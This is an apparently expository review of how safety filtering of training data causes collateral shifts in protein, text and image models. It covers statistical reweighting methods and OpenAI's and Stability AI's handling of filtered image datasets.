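They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of proteins. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries. Their narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. Biologists had already labelled the proteins by organism, so the filters could use those labels instead of a classifier that guesses from the content. This avoids most of the false positives that complicate the studies of text.

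The main measure was the model's loss, in units called nats. If a model gives the correct amino acid a probability p, its loss is

−ln(p)

A loss of 1 nat corresponds to a probability of 36.8%. Increasing the loss by 0.008 nats would lower that probability to 36.5%, and increasing it by 0.161 nats would lower it to 31.3%.

Maiwald and colleagues found effects of roughly these sizes. In the 650-million-parameter model, the widest filter raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats. Filtering changed the loss on non-viral proteins by at most 0.008 nats in either direction at every model size.

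To show that the non-viral change was negligible, they used an equivalence test. In an ordinary significance test, a researcher assumes that there is no difference and rejects this assumption only if the data strongly contradict it. Noisy data may fail to contradict it even when there is a real difference. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a margin, assumes that the true difference is at least that large, and concludes that it is smaller only if the data strongly contradict that assumption.

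Maiwald and colleagues used a margin of 0.02 nats. With Δ as the average change in loss, they tested two assumptions separately:

Δ ≥ 0.02 and Δ ≤ −0.02

Results on 3,000 non-viral proteins very strongly contradicted both the hypothesis that filtering does noticeable harm and the hypothesis that it helps noticeably (p < 3 × 10⁻¹²), so the average change almost certainly lies between the two limits. Treating a change of less than 0.02 nats as negligible is a matter of judgement, but 0.02 nats is only about an eighth of the loss on viral proteins in the 650-million-parameter model.

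The test accounts for variation between proteins but not between training runs, because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter. Still, the non-viral change was tiny at all five sizes, which would be unlikely if training runs varied a lot.

They also tested two practical skills. One was predicting how mutations affect a protein, which they scored by how well the model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory measurements. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins (95% confidence interval 96% to 103%), but only 36% as much on viral ones.

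The other skill was contact prediction, working out which distant parts of the chain touch once the protein has folded. Filtering made the largest model 2.8 percentage points less precise on viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, precision rose slightly, by 0.7 points at 650 million parameters and 0.6 points at 3 billion. One possible reason is that every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model without viral proteins got up to 5% more training on other proteins. The smallest model also improved, but Maiwald and colleagues report no such gain for the two sizes in between, so extra training alone may not explain the gains.

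Perhaps the best evidence that a filter can be narrow comes from an experiment that removed only some viral families from the pretraining data. The 650-million-parameter model got worse on those families and hardly changed on the others. The exceptions were mostly families with few test proteins, for which the estimates are less reliable.

This result may not carry over to text. It suggests that models learn each viral family mainly from its own proteins, so removing one family has little effect on what they learn about the others. School biology, medicine and weapons research share many more concepts, and a single document can contain all three. The protein study shows that clean removal is possible when the data divide into clear groups, but it doesn't show whether scientific writing divides that way.

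### Released models built this way

Developers have already released biological models trained on data filtered this way. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of ESM3-open found that filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins. Nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without its filter, so its good performance outside the filtered domain can't show that filtering did no harm there.

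### Small models and untested abilities

The text models in these studies had learned much less than the models companies now sell, which limits how much damage a test could reveal. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. On the harder set of 868 questions it scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scored 65%. Its MMLU score of 45% was only 20 points above guessing. Filtering can't remove much advanced biology from a model that would have learned little of it anyway, and a more capable model might depend more on the documents that the filter removed.

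The protein study is somewhat reassuring on this point. As the models grew, filtering hurt their performance on viral proteins more, but the non-viral loss stayed almost the same. However, the largest model has only 3 billion parameters, and neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues published a similar comparison across sizes for text.

Most of the evidence on scientific knowledge in text models also comes from multiple-choice questions. These are easy to run and compare, but they test whether a model can recognise a fact, not whether it can explain a disease to a patient, find a mistake in a research plan or work through a long scientific task. O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much data could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests miss.

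Medicine is an obvious place to look for lost ability, because the removed documents include biomedical papers. Deep Ignorance reports most of MMLU's medical questions as part of a broad average that also covers law and philosophy, so a loss in medicine alone might not be visible.

Non-technical writing about the COVID-19 pandemic, including articles about its economic and social effects, was a common source of false positives. A model trained on the retained data may also know less about what happened in 2020 and 2021, even in subjects such as sport and business, and the tests in these studies probably would not reveal it.

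The studies also did not test the models on dialects or compare how well they handle text about different groups of people. A list of virology terms is unlikely to match much everyday writing in African American English, so filtering with one may well avoid the harm that critics found with toxicity filters, but no one has measured this.

Finally, a model can relearn removed knowledge from suitable data, so even a filter with no side effects is not a complete safeguard.

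## The case for weighting: methods from surveys and covariate shift

A statistician might say that even a large collateral shift need not be permanent. Survey organisations face a similar problem whenever some people are less likely to answer than others. Storkey, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), gives the example of a street survey, which tends to miss people with poor mobility. Survey organisations correct for this by giving each answer from an underrepresented group a larger weight.

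A developer can do the same with training documents. If ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on document i of a model with parameters θ, weighted training minimises

L(θ) = Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the document's weight. Doubling a document's weight has the same effect on this average as including the document twice. A developer can also leave the loss alone and draw documents for training in proportion to their weights.

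### Inverse-probability weights

*A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) gave a general method for samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be chosen than others. The method weights each chosen member by 1 divided by its probability of being chosen, so a person with a one in ten chance of being in the sample stands for ten people.

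It takes only a few lines to prove that this works. Let yᵢ be any quantity attached to item i, such as a model's loss on it, and let Y be the total of yᵢ over the whole population. Let πᵢ be the probability that the sample includes item i, and let δᵢ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of Y is

Ŷ = Σ δᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the whole population, but items outside the sample contribute zero, so nobody needs to know their values. Only δᵢ depends on chance, and its average is πᵢ. Therefore

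E[Ŷ] = Σ πᵢ yᵢ / πᵢ = Σ yᵢ = Y

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples is the true total. This holds for any yᵢ, even if the items with low probabilities are very unusual, as long as every πᵢ is above zero. Without this condition, called overlap, some kinds of item would have no representative to weight.

To apply this to a filter, the developer must first choose a target distribution, the mix that the weighted data should match. In the two-dialect example, a natural target is the harmless part of the original data, since matching all of the original data would mean matching the harmful documents too. The harmless part has 980 documents in dialect A and 8,820 in dialect B. The filter kept 70% of those in dialect A and 97% of those in dialect B, so the weights are 1/0.70 = 1.43 and 1/0.97 = 1.03. The 686 retained documents in dialect A then count as 980,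 and A's share returns from 7.4% to 10%.

Statistical methods can't determine which target is right, and the choice matters more when harmful content is unevenly spread. In an earlier variant of the example, 10% of A and 2% of B were harmful, and a perfect filter lowered A's share from 10% to 9.3%. That filter kept every harmless document, so if the target is the harmless data, all the weights are 1 and A stays at 9.3%. A developer who wanted A back at 10% could instead weight A's documents by 1/0.90 and B's by 1/0.98, so that harmless A documents would stand in for the harmful ones.

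### Cells and known totals

Survey samplers choose people at random, so each person has a probability of selection, but a filter with a fixed threshold makes the same decision about a document every time. The 70% figure describes the harmless A documents as a group. Using it as each document's keep probability assumes that the harmless A documents the filter removed are like those it kept. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random within cells", where a cell is a group of items that share a weight.

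Survey organisations make the same assumption in post-stratification. They sort respondents into cells, for example by age and sex, and look up each cell's population count. If everyone had the same chance of selection, each respondent's weight is that count divided by the number of respondents in the cell. The weight of 1.43 for dialect A is a post-stratification weight, 980/686.

The assumption can fail badly. In the earlier version of the example, the harmless A documents were half song lyrics and half news, and all the documents the filter wrongly removed were lyrics. A weight of 1.43 for the whole dialect restores its share of the data, but the lyrics then count as 280 documents and the news as 700, when there were originally 490 of each. Splitting dialect A into smaller cells, one for lyrics and one for news, gives weights of 2.5 and 1 and restores both counts to 490.

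Weighting smaller cells requires more information. A developer may know how many documents there were in each dialect and in each genre, but not in each combination, or some combinations may have very few documents left. Statisticians then use raking, which Deming and Stephan proposed in 1940. Raking scales the dialects to match their known totals, which changes the genre totals. It then scales the genres to match their known totals, which moves the dialect totals slightly off, and repeats both steps until both sets of totals fit. Fienberg's *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables* gave a fairly simple geometric proof that the procedure converges.

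To try raking on the example, suppose that dialect B originally had 882 harmless lyrics and 7,938 harmless news reports, and that the 265 documents mistakenly removed from it were also all lyrics. The table shows the actual and weighted counts of harmless A documents in each genre.

| Method | Lyrics in A | News in A |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 490 | 490 |
| Retained data, no weights | 196 | 490 |
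| One weight per dialect | 280 | 700 |
| Raking to dialect and genre totals | 385 | 595 |
| One weight per combination of dialect and genre | 490 | 490 |

Raking removes about half the error left by the dialect weights. It multiplies the weight of each combination of dialect and genre by one factor for the dialect and one for the genre, so it can fully undo a filter only if the keep probabilities are also a product of a dialect factor and a genre factor. They aren't here, because the filter kept all the news in both dialects but 40% of the lyrics in A and 70% of those in B.

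Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, showed that post-stratification and raking are both cases of a more general method, calibration. The statistician starts with weights dᵢ, such as inverse-probability weights, and looks for new weights wᵢ that are as close to them as possible and satisfy

Σ wᵢ xᵢ = known total of x

Here x can be any list of measurements, including group membership. A developer could use it to match the number of words in each dialect as well as the number of documents. Filtering can change these two counts by very different amounts, as it did in C4, where the blocklist removed mostly long pages.

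The weights depend on how one measures closeness. The simplest measure, based on squared differences, can produce negative weights, which in training would push a model away from a document. The measure that leads to raking keeps all weights positive but can make some extremely large. Deville and Särndal therefore proposed versions with lower and upper limits. They proved that in large samples all these versions give estimates with almost the same variance, so a statistician can choose the one whose weights look most sensible.

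Weighting often requires little information. Deville and Särndal mention a French employment survey of about 130,000 people. Its estimates for single categories, such as age groups, were precise enough for statisticians to treat as true values when weighting other surveys, though its estimates for combinations of categories were less reliable. A developer could likewise label a large random sample of the original data once and use the resulting totals to weight several filtered versions.

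Survey organisations also use calibration to correct non-response bias. Non-response resembles filtering more closely than planned sampling does. *The calibration approach in survey theory and practice* (Särndal, 2008) reviews these methods.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes up for missing documents by relying more heavily on the remaining ones, so chance features of those documents have more influence. The effective sample size measures this cost. It is the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision, and the usual formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

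effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the two-dialect example, this gives

9,800² / (686/0.70² + 8,555/0.97²) ≈ 9,153

The filter left 9,241 documents, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by less than 1%. With a loss this small, a statistician would see little reason not to use the weights.

Weighting reduces precision much more if the filter removes nearly all of a group. Suppose it had removed 95% of the harmless A documents. Only 49 would remain, each with a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would be about 3,347 out of 8,604 documents. The weights would still bring A's share back to 10%, but the dataset would lose more than half of its precision.

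A common compromise is to trim the weights by capping the largest ones. The table shows the effect on this harsher version of the example.

| Largest weight allowed | Dialect A's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no weighting) | 0.6% | 8,604 |
| 5 | 2.7% | 7,964 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 6,194 |
| 20 (no trimming) | 10.0% | 3,347 |

Trimming the weights adds some bias but increases precision, which can be worthwhile even when the exact weights are known. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that, for one type of model, a well-chosen cap on the weights can make the model approach its best possible fit faster as the data grow.

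Kish's formula gives one figure for the whole dataset, which can be misleading about a small group. Even with an effective sample size of 3,347, the model would learn about harmless writing in dialect A from only 49 documents. The formula also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the quantity being estimated, so it is only a rough guide for a model's loss.

### What the developer knows and the pollster doesn't

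A survey organisation usually knows little about the people who didn't answer, beyond perhaps their ages and addresses. It doesn't know what they would have said, so it can't check whether they resemble the people who did answer. A developer, by contrast, still has the documents the filter removed and can read them.

This lets the developer measure keep probabilities directly. In the example, the filter removed 314 documents in dialect A, of which 20 were harmful. The developer doesn't know the second number, but can estimate it by having someone read a random sample of the removed documents. If a reader checked 100 of the 314 and found 94 harmless, the estimated weight for dialect A would be 1.43, with a margin of error of about 0.02.

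The developer can also test whether the cells are fine enough by comparing the harmless documents removed from each cell with the documents retained in it. If, within a dialect, the harmless removed documents are mostly lyrics and the retained ones are mostly news, dialect alone is too coarse a cell. A pollster can rarely run this test because it requires answers from the people who didn't respond.

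For a small dataset, putting the harmless documents back would be better than weighting. But C4's blocklist removed 30 million pages, too many for a developer to read. Reading a few thousand would be enough to estimate weights for the larger groups, though this still depends on agreement about what is harmless, and people often disagree.

### When a model needs weights

Machine-learning researchers arrived at similar weights in a different way. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) studies models that predict an output y from an input x. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between training and use, but the relationship between input and output stays the same. Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the cancer risk of a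 given habit.

Shimodaira showed that even when the relationship to be learned hasn't changed, such a shift matters if the model cannot fit that relationship exactly. The best weight in a large sample is then the density ratio, which is how common an input is in the target data divided by how common it is in the training data.

An invented example makes the reason clearer. Suppose that a certain word follows a certain phrase 60% of the time in dialect A and 10% of the time in dialect B, and that a very simple model can't tell the dialects apart. It has to give one probability for both. Trained on the original mix, with 10% of documents in A, it would settle on

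0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10% = 15%

A model that can't recognise the dialect would learn a single rate of 13.7% from the retained data, where A's share is 7.4%. The weights would bring that rate back to 15%. A better model that recognises the dialect would learn 60% for A and 10% for the rest from either dataset, so it wouldn't need the weights.

The general proof for the better model is short. Suppose that some parameters θ* describe the true relationship exactly. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, compares the expected loss of any other parameters θ with that of θ* at a single input x:

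E[−log p_θ(y|x)] − E[−log p_θ*(y|x)] = KL(p_θ* ‖ p_θ) ≥ 0

The term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. So θ* does at least as well as any alternative at every input, and therefore for every mix of inputs. Weights can't improve on that and only reduce the effective sample size, which is why Shimodaira found that equal weights are best for large samples if the model is correct.

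Whether weighting is worthwhile for covariate shift thus depends on how close the model is to being correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that modern models have so many parameters that they come close enough for this theory to apply. Gogolashvili and colleagues agree that extra capacity helps, but they prove that it isn't enough on its own. If even a flexible model can't represent the truth, training without weights leads to the best approximation for the training data, which may not be the best one for the target.

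Storkey is more sceptical. He thinks weighting mainly saves computation, because it lets a simple model concentrate on the inputs that matter. A richer model could fit all the inputs and would not need weighting. Experiments by Gretton, Smola and colleagues, elsewhere in Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, give him some support. Weighting helped a lot when the model was too simple for the data, but when they chose the model's complexity to suit the data, it usually made no difference or made the results slightly worse. These were small models, and the evidence on large neural networks needs separate treatment.

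### Filters that judge the output

The argument that a good enough model needs no weights has a gap, because a safety filter doesn't usually cause pure covariate shift. For a model that turns captions into images, the caption is the input and the image is the output. A filter that judges images therefore selects on the output, and this changes the relationship that the model is supposed to learn. If the filter keeps image y with caption x with probability k(x, y), the retained data follow

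q(y|x) = p(y|x) k(x, y) / K(x)

where K(x) is the share of images with caption x that the filter keeps. Unless k is the same for all the images with a given caption, q(y|x) differs from p(y|x). Storkey classes this as sample selection bias, and notes that data cleaning can cause it. If someone collecting handwriting samples discards the illegible ones, for example, letters that people tend to write unclearly become rarer.

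Suppose that 100 images have the caption "a singer on stage", half of them showing women and half showing men. A filter removes 20 of the images of women and 5 of the images of men, which leaves 30 and 45. A model that fits the remaining data perfectly would draw a woman for this caption 40% of the time. To restore the even split, the weights have to depend on the image, with 50/30 = 1.67 for each image of a woman and 50/45 = 1.11 for each image of a man. Giving the caption a larger weight would increase the influence of all 75 images equally, so the share of women would stay at 40%.

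Text filters have the same effect on language models because they judge a whole document, including the words that the model is learning to predict. A perfect model can recognise the dialect once it has seen enough of a document, but after the first few words its predictions may still depend on the mix of dialects in the training data. In the earlier example, it would then learn 13.7% instead of 15%, like the simple model.

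Horvitz and Thompson's proof doesn't distinguish between inputs and outputs, so it still holds when the probability of keeping an example depends on both. A generative model also learns the mix of data itself, so the weights can matter however good the model is.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Cells work well for a few categories such as dialect and genre, but images and documents differ in too many ways. It would be very hard to estimate how common each kind of image is in two datasets and then divide to get the ratio. In another chapter of the same book, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer show how a classifier can estimate the ratio directly.

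The developer mixes items from the target data and the retained data and trains a classifier to tell which dataset each item came from. Let r be the share of the mixture that comes from the target data, let p(x) and q(x) be how common item x is in the target and retained data, and let c(x) be the probability that x came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

c(x) = r p(x) / [r p(x) + (1 − r) q(x)]

and the probability that it came from the retained data is

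1 − c(x) = (1 − r) q(x) / [r p(x) + (1 − r) q(x)]

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator. Rearranging gives the density ratio:

p(x) / q(x) = [(1 − r) / r] × c(x) / [1 − c(x)]

With equal numbers of documents from both datasets, the first factor is 1. In the two-dialect example, a classifier that knew only the dialect would give A documents a probability of 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.0742) = 0.574 of coming from the target, so their ratio would be 0.574/0.426, or about 1.35. For B documents it would be 0.97. These ratios are smaller than the inverse-probability weights of 1.43 and 1.03 only because they are scaled to average 1. Both sets of weights give an A document about 1.39 times the influence of a B document, so they have the same effect on training.

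A developer who has kept the removed items can use a simpler version. The classifier learns to tell retained harmless items from removed harmless items, and the weight for a retained item x is 1 divided by the classifier's estimate of the probability that the filter kept x. Bickel and colleagues give the example of a bank that knows which customers it refused a loan but not whether they would have repaid it. The developer is better off than the bank because it has the removed documents in full.

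The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, especially near 1. With equal numbers from both datasets, raising the probability from 0.95 to 0.98 raises the weight from 19 to 49. If the classifier learns the filter's rule, such as a list of banned words, every retained item will look like one the filter was certain to keep, and all the weights will be equal. The classifier therefore has to use broader features, such as dialect and subject, and the developer again has to assume that items are missing at random given those features.

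The weights also depend on the developer's choice of target data. If the target is the original data with the harmful items still in it, the retained items that most resemble those harmful items may get the largest weights.

Kernel mean matching, the method that Gretton and colleagues tested, needs no classifier. It describes each item by a long list of features and chooses weights that make the features' weighted average in the retained data match their average in the target data. With suitable features, two distributions have the same averages only if they are identical. The method also caps each weight, which works like trimming. Its standard form compares every pair of retained items, or about 500 quadrillion pairs for a billion documents, so it is better suited to small datasets.

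### A test on generated faces

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, tested classifier weights on a model that generates faces. They split a collection of celebrity photographs into a large biased set, in which 90% of the faces were female, and a reference set with equal numbers of women and men. They trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart, without gender labels, and used its output to weight the biased set. They then trained an image generator on both sets. They repeated this with reference sets between 10% and 100% of the size of the biased one.

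On average, weighting brought the gender mix of the generated faces 49.3% closer to the reference mix than training with equal weights did. In one sample of 100 generated faces, a separate classifier labeled 52 as women and 48 as men. When the biased set was 80% female, the improvement was 23.9%. In a harder test with both gender and black hair, the improvement was 32.5%.

Two simpler approaches did worse than weighting. A generator trained only on the reference set produced no recognisable faces. Another was trained with labels for which set each image came from, so that it could later generate images like those in the reference set. Weighting beat this second approach by 25.0% in the test with 90% women, but by only 4.4% in the test with two attributes.

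Weighting slightly reduced image quality, probably in part because it also reduced precision. Exact weights for the set with 90% women would be 5 for men and 0.56 for women, and by Kish's formula the set's effective size would be 36% of its actual size. Choi and colleagues also point out that the additional male faces come from a small number of photographs, so they vary less in other ways.

The experiment is good evidence that weights can change what a generative model produces, and that a classifier can find those weights without anyone naming the underrepresented group. OpenAI applied the same idea to DALL·E 2's filtered images. But Choi and colleagues created the imbalance by choosing how many faces of each kind to include, so the men in the biased set should look much like the men in the reference set. A safety filter removes particular images of women or particular documents in a dialect,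 and the ones it leaves may be poor substitutes for those it removed.

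## What happened when OpenAI reweighted a filtered image dataset

In 2022, OpenAI used classifier weights to try to undo a shift that its safety filters had caused. It had filtered hundreds of millions of captioned images for DALL·E 2, and it described how the filters changed the data, how it calculated the weights, and how a model trained with them behaved. This was a more realistic test than Choi and colleagues' experiment on generated faces, but OpenAI published far fewer results.

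### How the filters changed the data

The filters targeted graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, OpenAI wrote a description of what to remove, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained a classifier. To reduce false positives, people checked images that the classifier flagged when set to catch nearly all harmful images. To find harmful images that the classifiers missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, identified the harmful images they tended to miss, and had people label similar images from the rest of the dataset.

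The final filters still favoured recall, so most of the roughly 5% of images that they removed were harmless.

OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. As intended, the filtered model generally produced less explicit and violent material when asked for it. It also drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", an unwanted effect of the filtering.

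To see whether the data had changed in the same direction, OpenAI counted words in the image captions before and after filtering. The filters had judged only the images, but the captions could show which subjects had become rarer. The frequency of "woman" had fallen by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. The count took only a few minutes on OpenAI's computing cluster, so this is a quick check for any developer who has captions and still has the original data.

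### Turning a classifier's guesses into weights

OpenAI explains reweighting with a hypothetical dataset that is half cat photos and half dog photos. A filter removes 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos, so cats make up two thirds of what remains. A model trained on the remaining photos would probably draw more cats than dogs. Doubling the training loss on every dog photo corrects this.

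Real images don't fall into two neat categories, so OpenAI estimated the weights with a classifier, as Choi and colleagues had. Because it used equal numbers of original and retained images, the weight is the odds that an image came from the original data. A probability of 0.8, for example, gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The table applies this method to 100 cats and 100 dogs, with a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs perfectly but uses no other information.

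| | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 100 | 100 |
| Retained photos | 50 | 25 |
| Probability of coming from the original data | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Weighted count | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Dogs get twice the weight of cats, as in OpenAI's version, and the weighted counts are equal.

OpenAI's classifier was a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses features another model has already extracted. Those features came from a small version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. OpenAI deliberately chose a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories rather than the filters' exact rule.

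A weight of 4 would indicate a severe loss of similar images. The weight is the density ratio K/k(x), where K is the share of all images that the filters kept and k(x) is the share of images like x that they kept. OpenAI's filters kept about 95% of the data, so a weight of 4 would mean that they kept about 24% of images like x (0.95/4). Images of a kind that the filters never removed would get a weight of 0.95.

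Such large weights would have to be rare. If the filters removed three quarters of some kind of image but only 5% of the whole dataset, that kind can't have been very common. At most about 1.6% of the retained images could therefore have an ideal weight of 4 or more. If no weight exceeded 4, the effective sample size would be at least 87% of the retained images. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used, but the loss of precision was probably modest.

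### How well the weights worked

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" each differed from their original levels by only 1%, one above and one below. OpenAI's post lists the words and figures in an inconsistent order, so it is unclear which was which. Either way, the ratio of "woman" to "man" was about 2% above or below its original value, whereas filtering alone had lowered it by 8.5% (0.86/0.94 = 0.915).

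The weights also reduced the change for most, but not all, of the other words that OpenAI checked. OpenAI found it reassuring that weights based on images had improved a measure based on text. However, the two are not entirely independent, because CLIP learns from images and text together and its features already reflect how people tend to describe a picture.

Word counts can show that the weighted data resemble the original data in one respect, but not which pictures of women gained influence. OpenAI weighted the filtered data to match the whole original dataset, including the sexual images, so the largest weights may have gone to harmless images that looked most like the removed ones. Extra weight on swimwear photos, for example, could restore the frequency of "woman" without teaching the model anything more about women in business.

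OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model using the weights and tested it again on the examples where it had already found bias. The reweighted model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. If extra weight had gone only to pictures such as swimwear photos, results on the biased examples would probably not have improved so much.

However, OpenAI published no counts of the model's outputs, so readers can't tell whether women went from 1% of the images for "a ceo" to 5% or to 30%. OpenAI also chose the examples because filtering had visibly changed them, so they provide little evidence about prompts on which the filtered model had seemed fine. Weighting could have made the results for some of those prompts worse.

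Fine-tuning also gave the model extra training, and OpenAI doesn't mention a control copy fine-tuned without the weights. More training on the same filtered images seems unlikely to have made women appear more often in the model's output, so the weights probably caused most of the improvement. A control would have settled this, and it would have taken much less compute than training another model from scratch.

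Results from the released version of DALL·E 2 can't fill these gaps. *See how biased AI image models are*, from href.leiden.digital, reports that Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues found that it produced white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director". The model was trained on reweighted data, but OpenAI had only aimed to make it no more biased than a model trained on unfiltered data. The original data already leaned towards men, so successful weights would have restored that bias too. Judging the weights by this figure would require the same figure for a DALL·E 2 trained on the original data.

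*Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes another change OpenAI made to the product in July 2022, a technique that the system applies when a prompt mentions a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal test, users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was applied. Images made since this change therefore reflect both the training data and the technique.

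### Why the change in CEO images was so large

The change in the word counts is far too small to explain the CEO images by itself. Suppose 20% of the CEOs the unfiltered model drew were women, or one woman for every four men. If filtering reduced that ratio by 8.5%, as it did for the two words overall, women would still make up 18.6% of the CEOs. To reduce their share to 2%, the filters would have had to keep pictures of female CEOs at about a twelfth of the rate for male CEOs.

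The two causes that OpenAI suspected, sexualised images of women in the dataset and bias in the classifiers, would both make a filter remove more images of women than of men. But neither obviously explains why a filter would remove nearly all business photographs of women. OpenAI could have checked whether this happened by counting the women and men in images captioned "ceo" before and after filtering.

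Captions also differ from prompts, which makes training data and outputs hard to compare. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2024) studied this problem in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator whose training data were public. For 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in the training images with the share in images generated from four simple prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]". They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt, and used CLIP to classify the gender of the person shown.

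They measured how much further the generated images were from an even split than the training images were. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

|G − 50| − |T − 50|

For example, if women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% of those in the generated images, the gap from an even split would grow from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which suggests that the model greatly exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

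Most of this effect came from the choice of captions. People are more likely to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for female mechanics mentioned gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so the relevant training images were those whose captions didn't mention it either. These images contained fewer women in male-dominated jobs. The table shows how the average changed as Seshadri and colleagues made the captions and prompts more alike.

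| Captions used in the comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't mention gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves, used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is low partly because many of those captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, it was 2.05 points, which is still small.

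OpenAI's word count has the same weakness as the comparison in the first row. It includes every caption with the word "woman", whatever the subject, while the prompt was "a ceo". It also leaves out captions like "CEO of a software company", which are probably among the most important for this prompt. The 14% and 6% figures are therefore a poor guide to the change in CEO images.

However, mismatched captions can't explain the difference between the two GLIDE models, because OpenAI gave both the same prompt. The data or the training must have differed. If GLIDE reflects its data as closely as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does, the filters may have removed far more of the relevant pictures of women than the overall count suggests. The difference could also be due to chance, since OpenAI compared only one model of each type.

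The choice of prompt may also have made the effect look unusually large. Seshadri and colleagues found that women made up 9.4% of the images for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and 65.1% for "A photo of an attorney at work". Because results can depend this much on wording, a large effect on one prompt is good evidence that filtering can change a model's outputs, but poor evidence of how large the change typically is.

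### Filtering less instead of weighting more

In 2022, OpenAI suggested that better filters could reduce bias further by letting it keep more of the data. A more accurate filter has an advantage over reweighting because it keeps more pictures of women, while reweighting can only increase the influence of those that the old filter left.

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery. According to the card, loosening the broad filters enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women. The card gives no figures for either effect and doesn't compare the new filters with reweighting, so it isn't evidence that reweighting had failed. It does suggest that OpenAI thought the loss of harmless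 images was worth fixing by changing the filters.

By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female, and young. OpenAI says these tendencies resemble those of DALL·E 2, which drew so few women as CEOs. A model can evidently draw many women overall but very few in certain jobs, which is another reason not to rely on a single total.

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had a similar problem with its filter. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a training set taken from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images. The company removed adult content with a detector from LAION, the organisation that built the collection. Fortune (2022) reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that a model that could draw both children and pornography would be a recipe for disaster, so the company had to prevent one or the other.

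Two weeks later, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) acknowledged that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. According to the model card in Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, the filter's detector scores each image from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and version 2.0 used a strict cutoff of 0.1. For version 2.1, Stability AI trained the 2.0 model for another 55,000 steps with the same cutoff, then for 155,000 steps with a cutoff of 0.98.

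Stability AI says the looser filter still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, and that version 2.1 drew people better and got their hands and anatomy right more often. Both versions used the same new text encoder, the part of the model that interprets prompts, so the encoder can't explain the improvement. Extra training could explain part of it, and the company published no measurements. Still, the case suggests a developer can repair some of the damage late in training by restoring wrongly filtered images.

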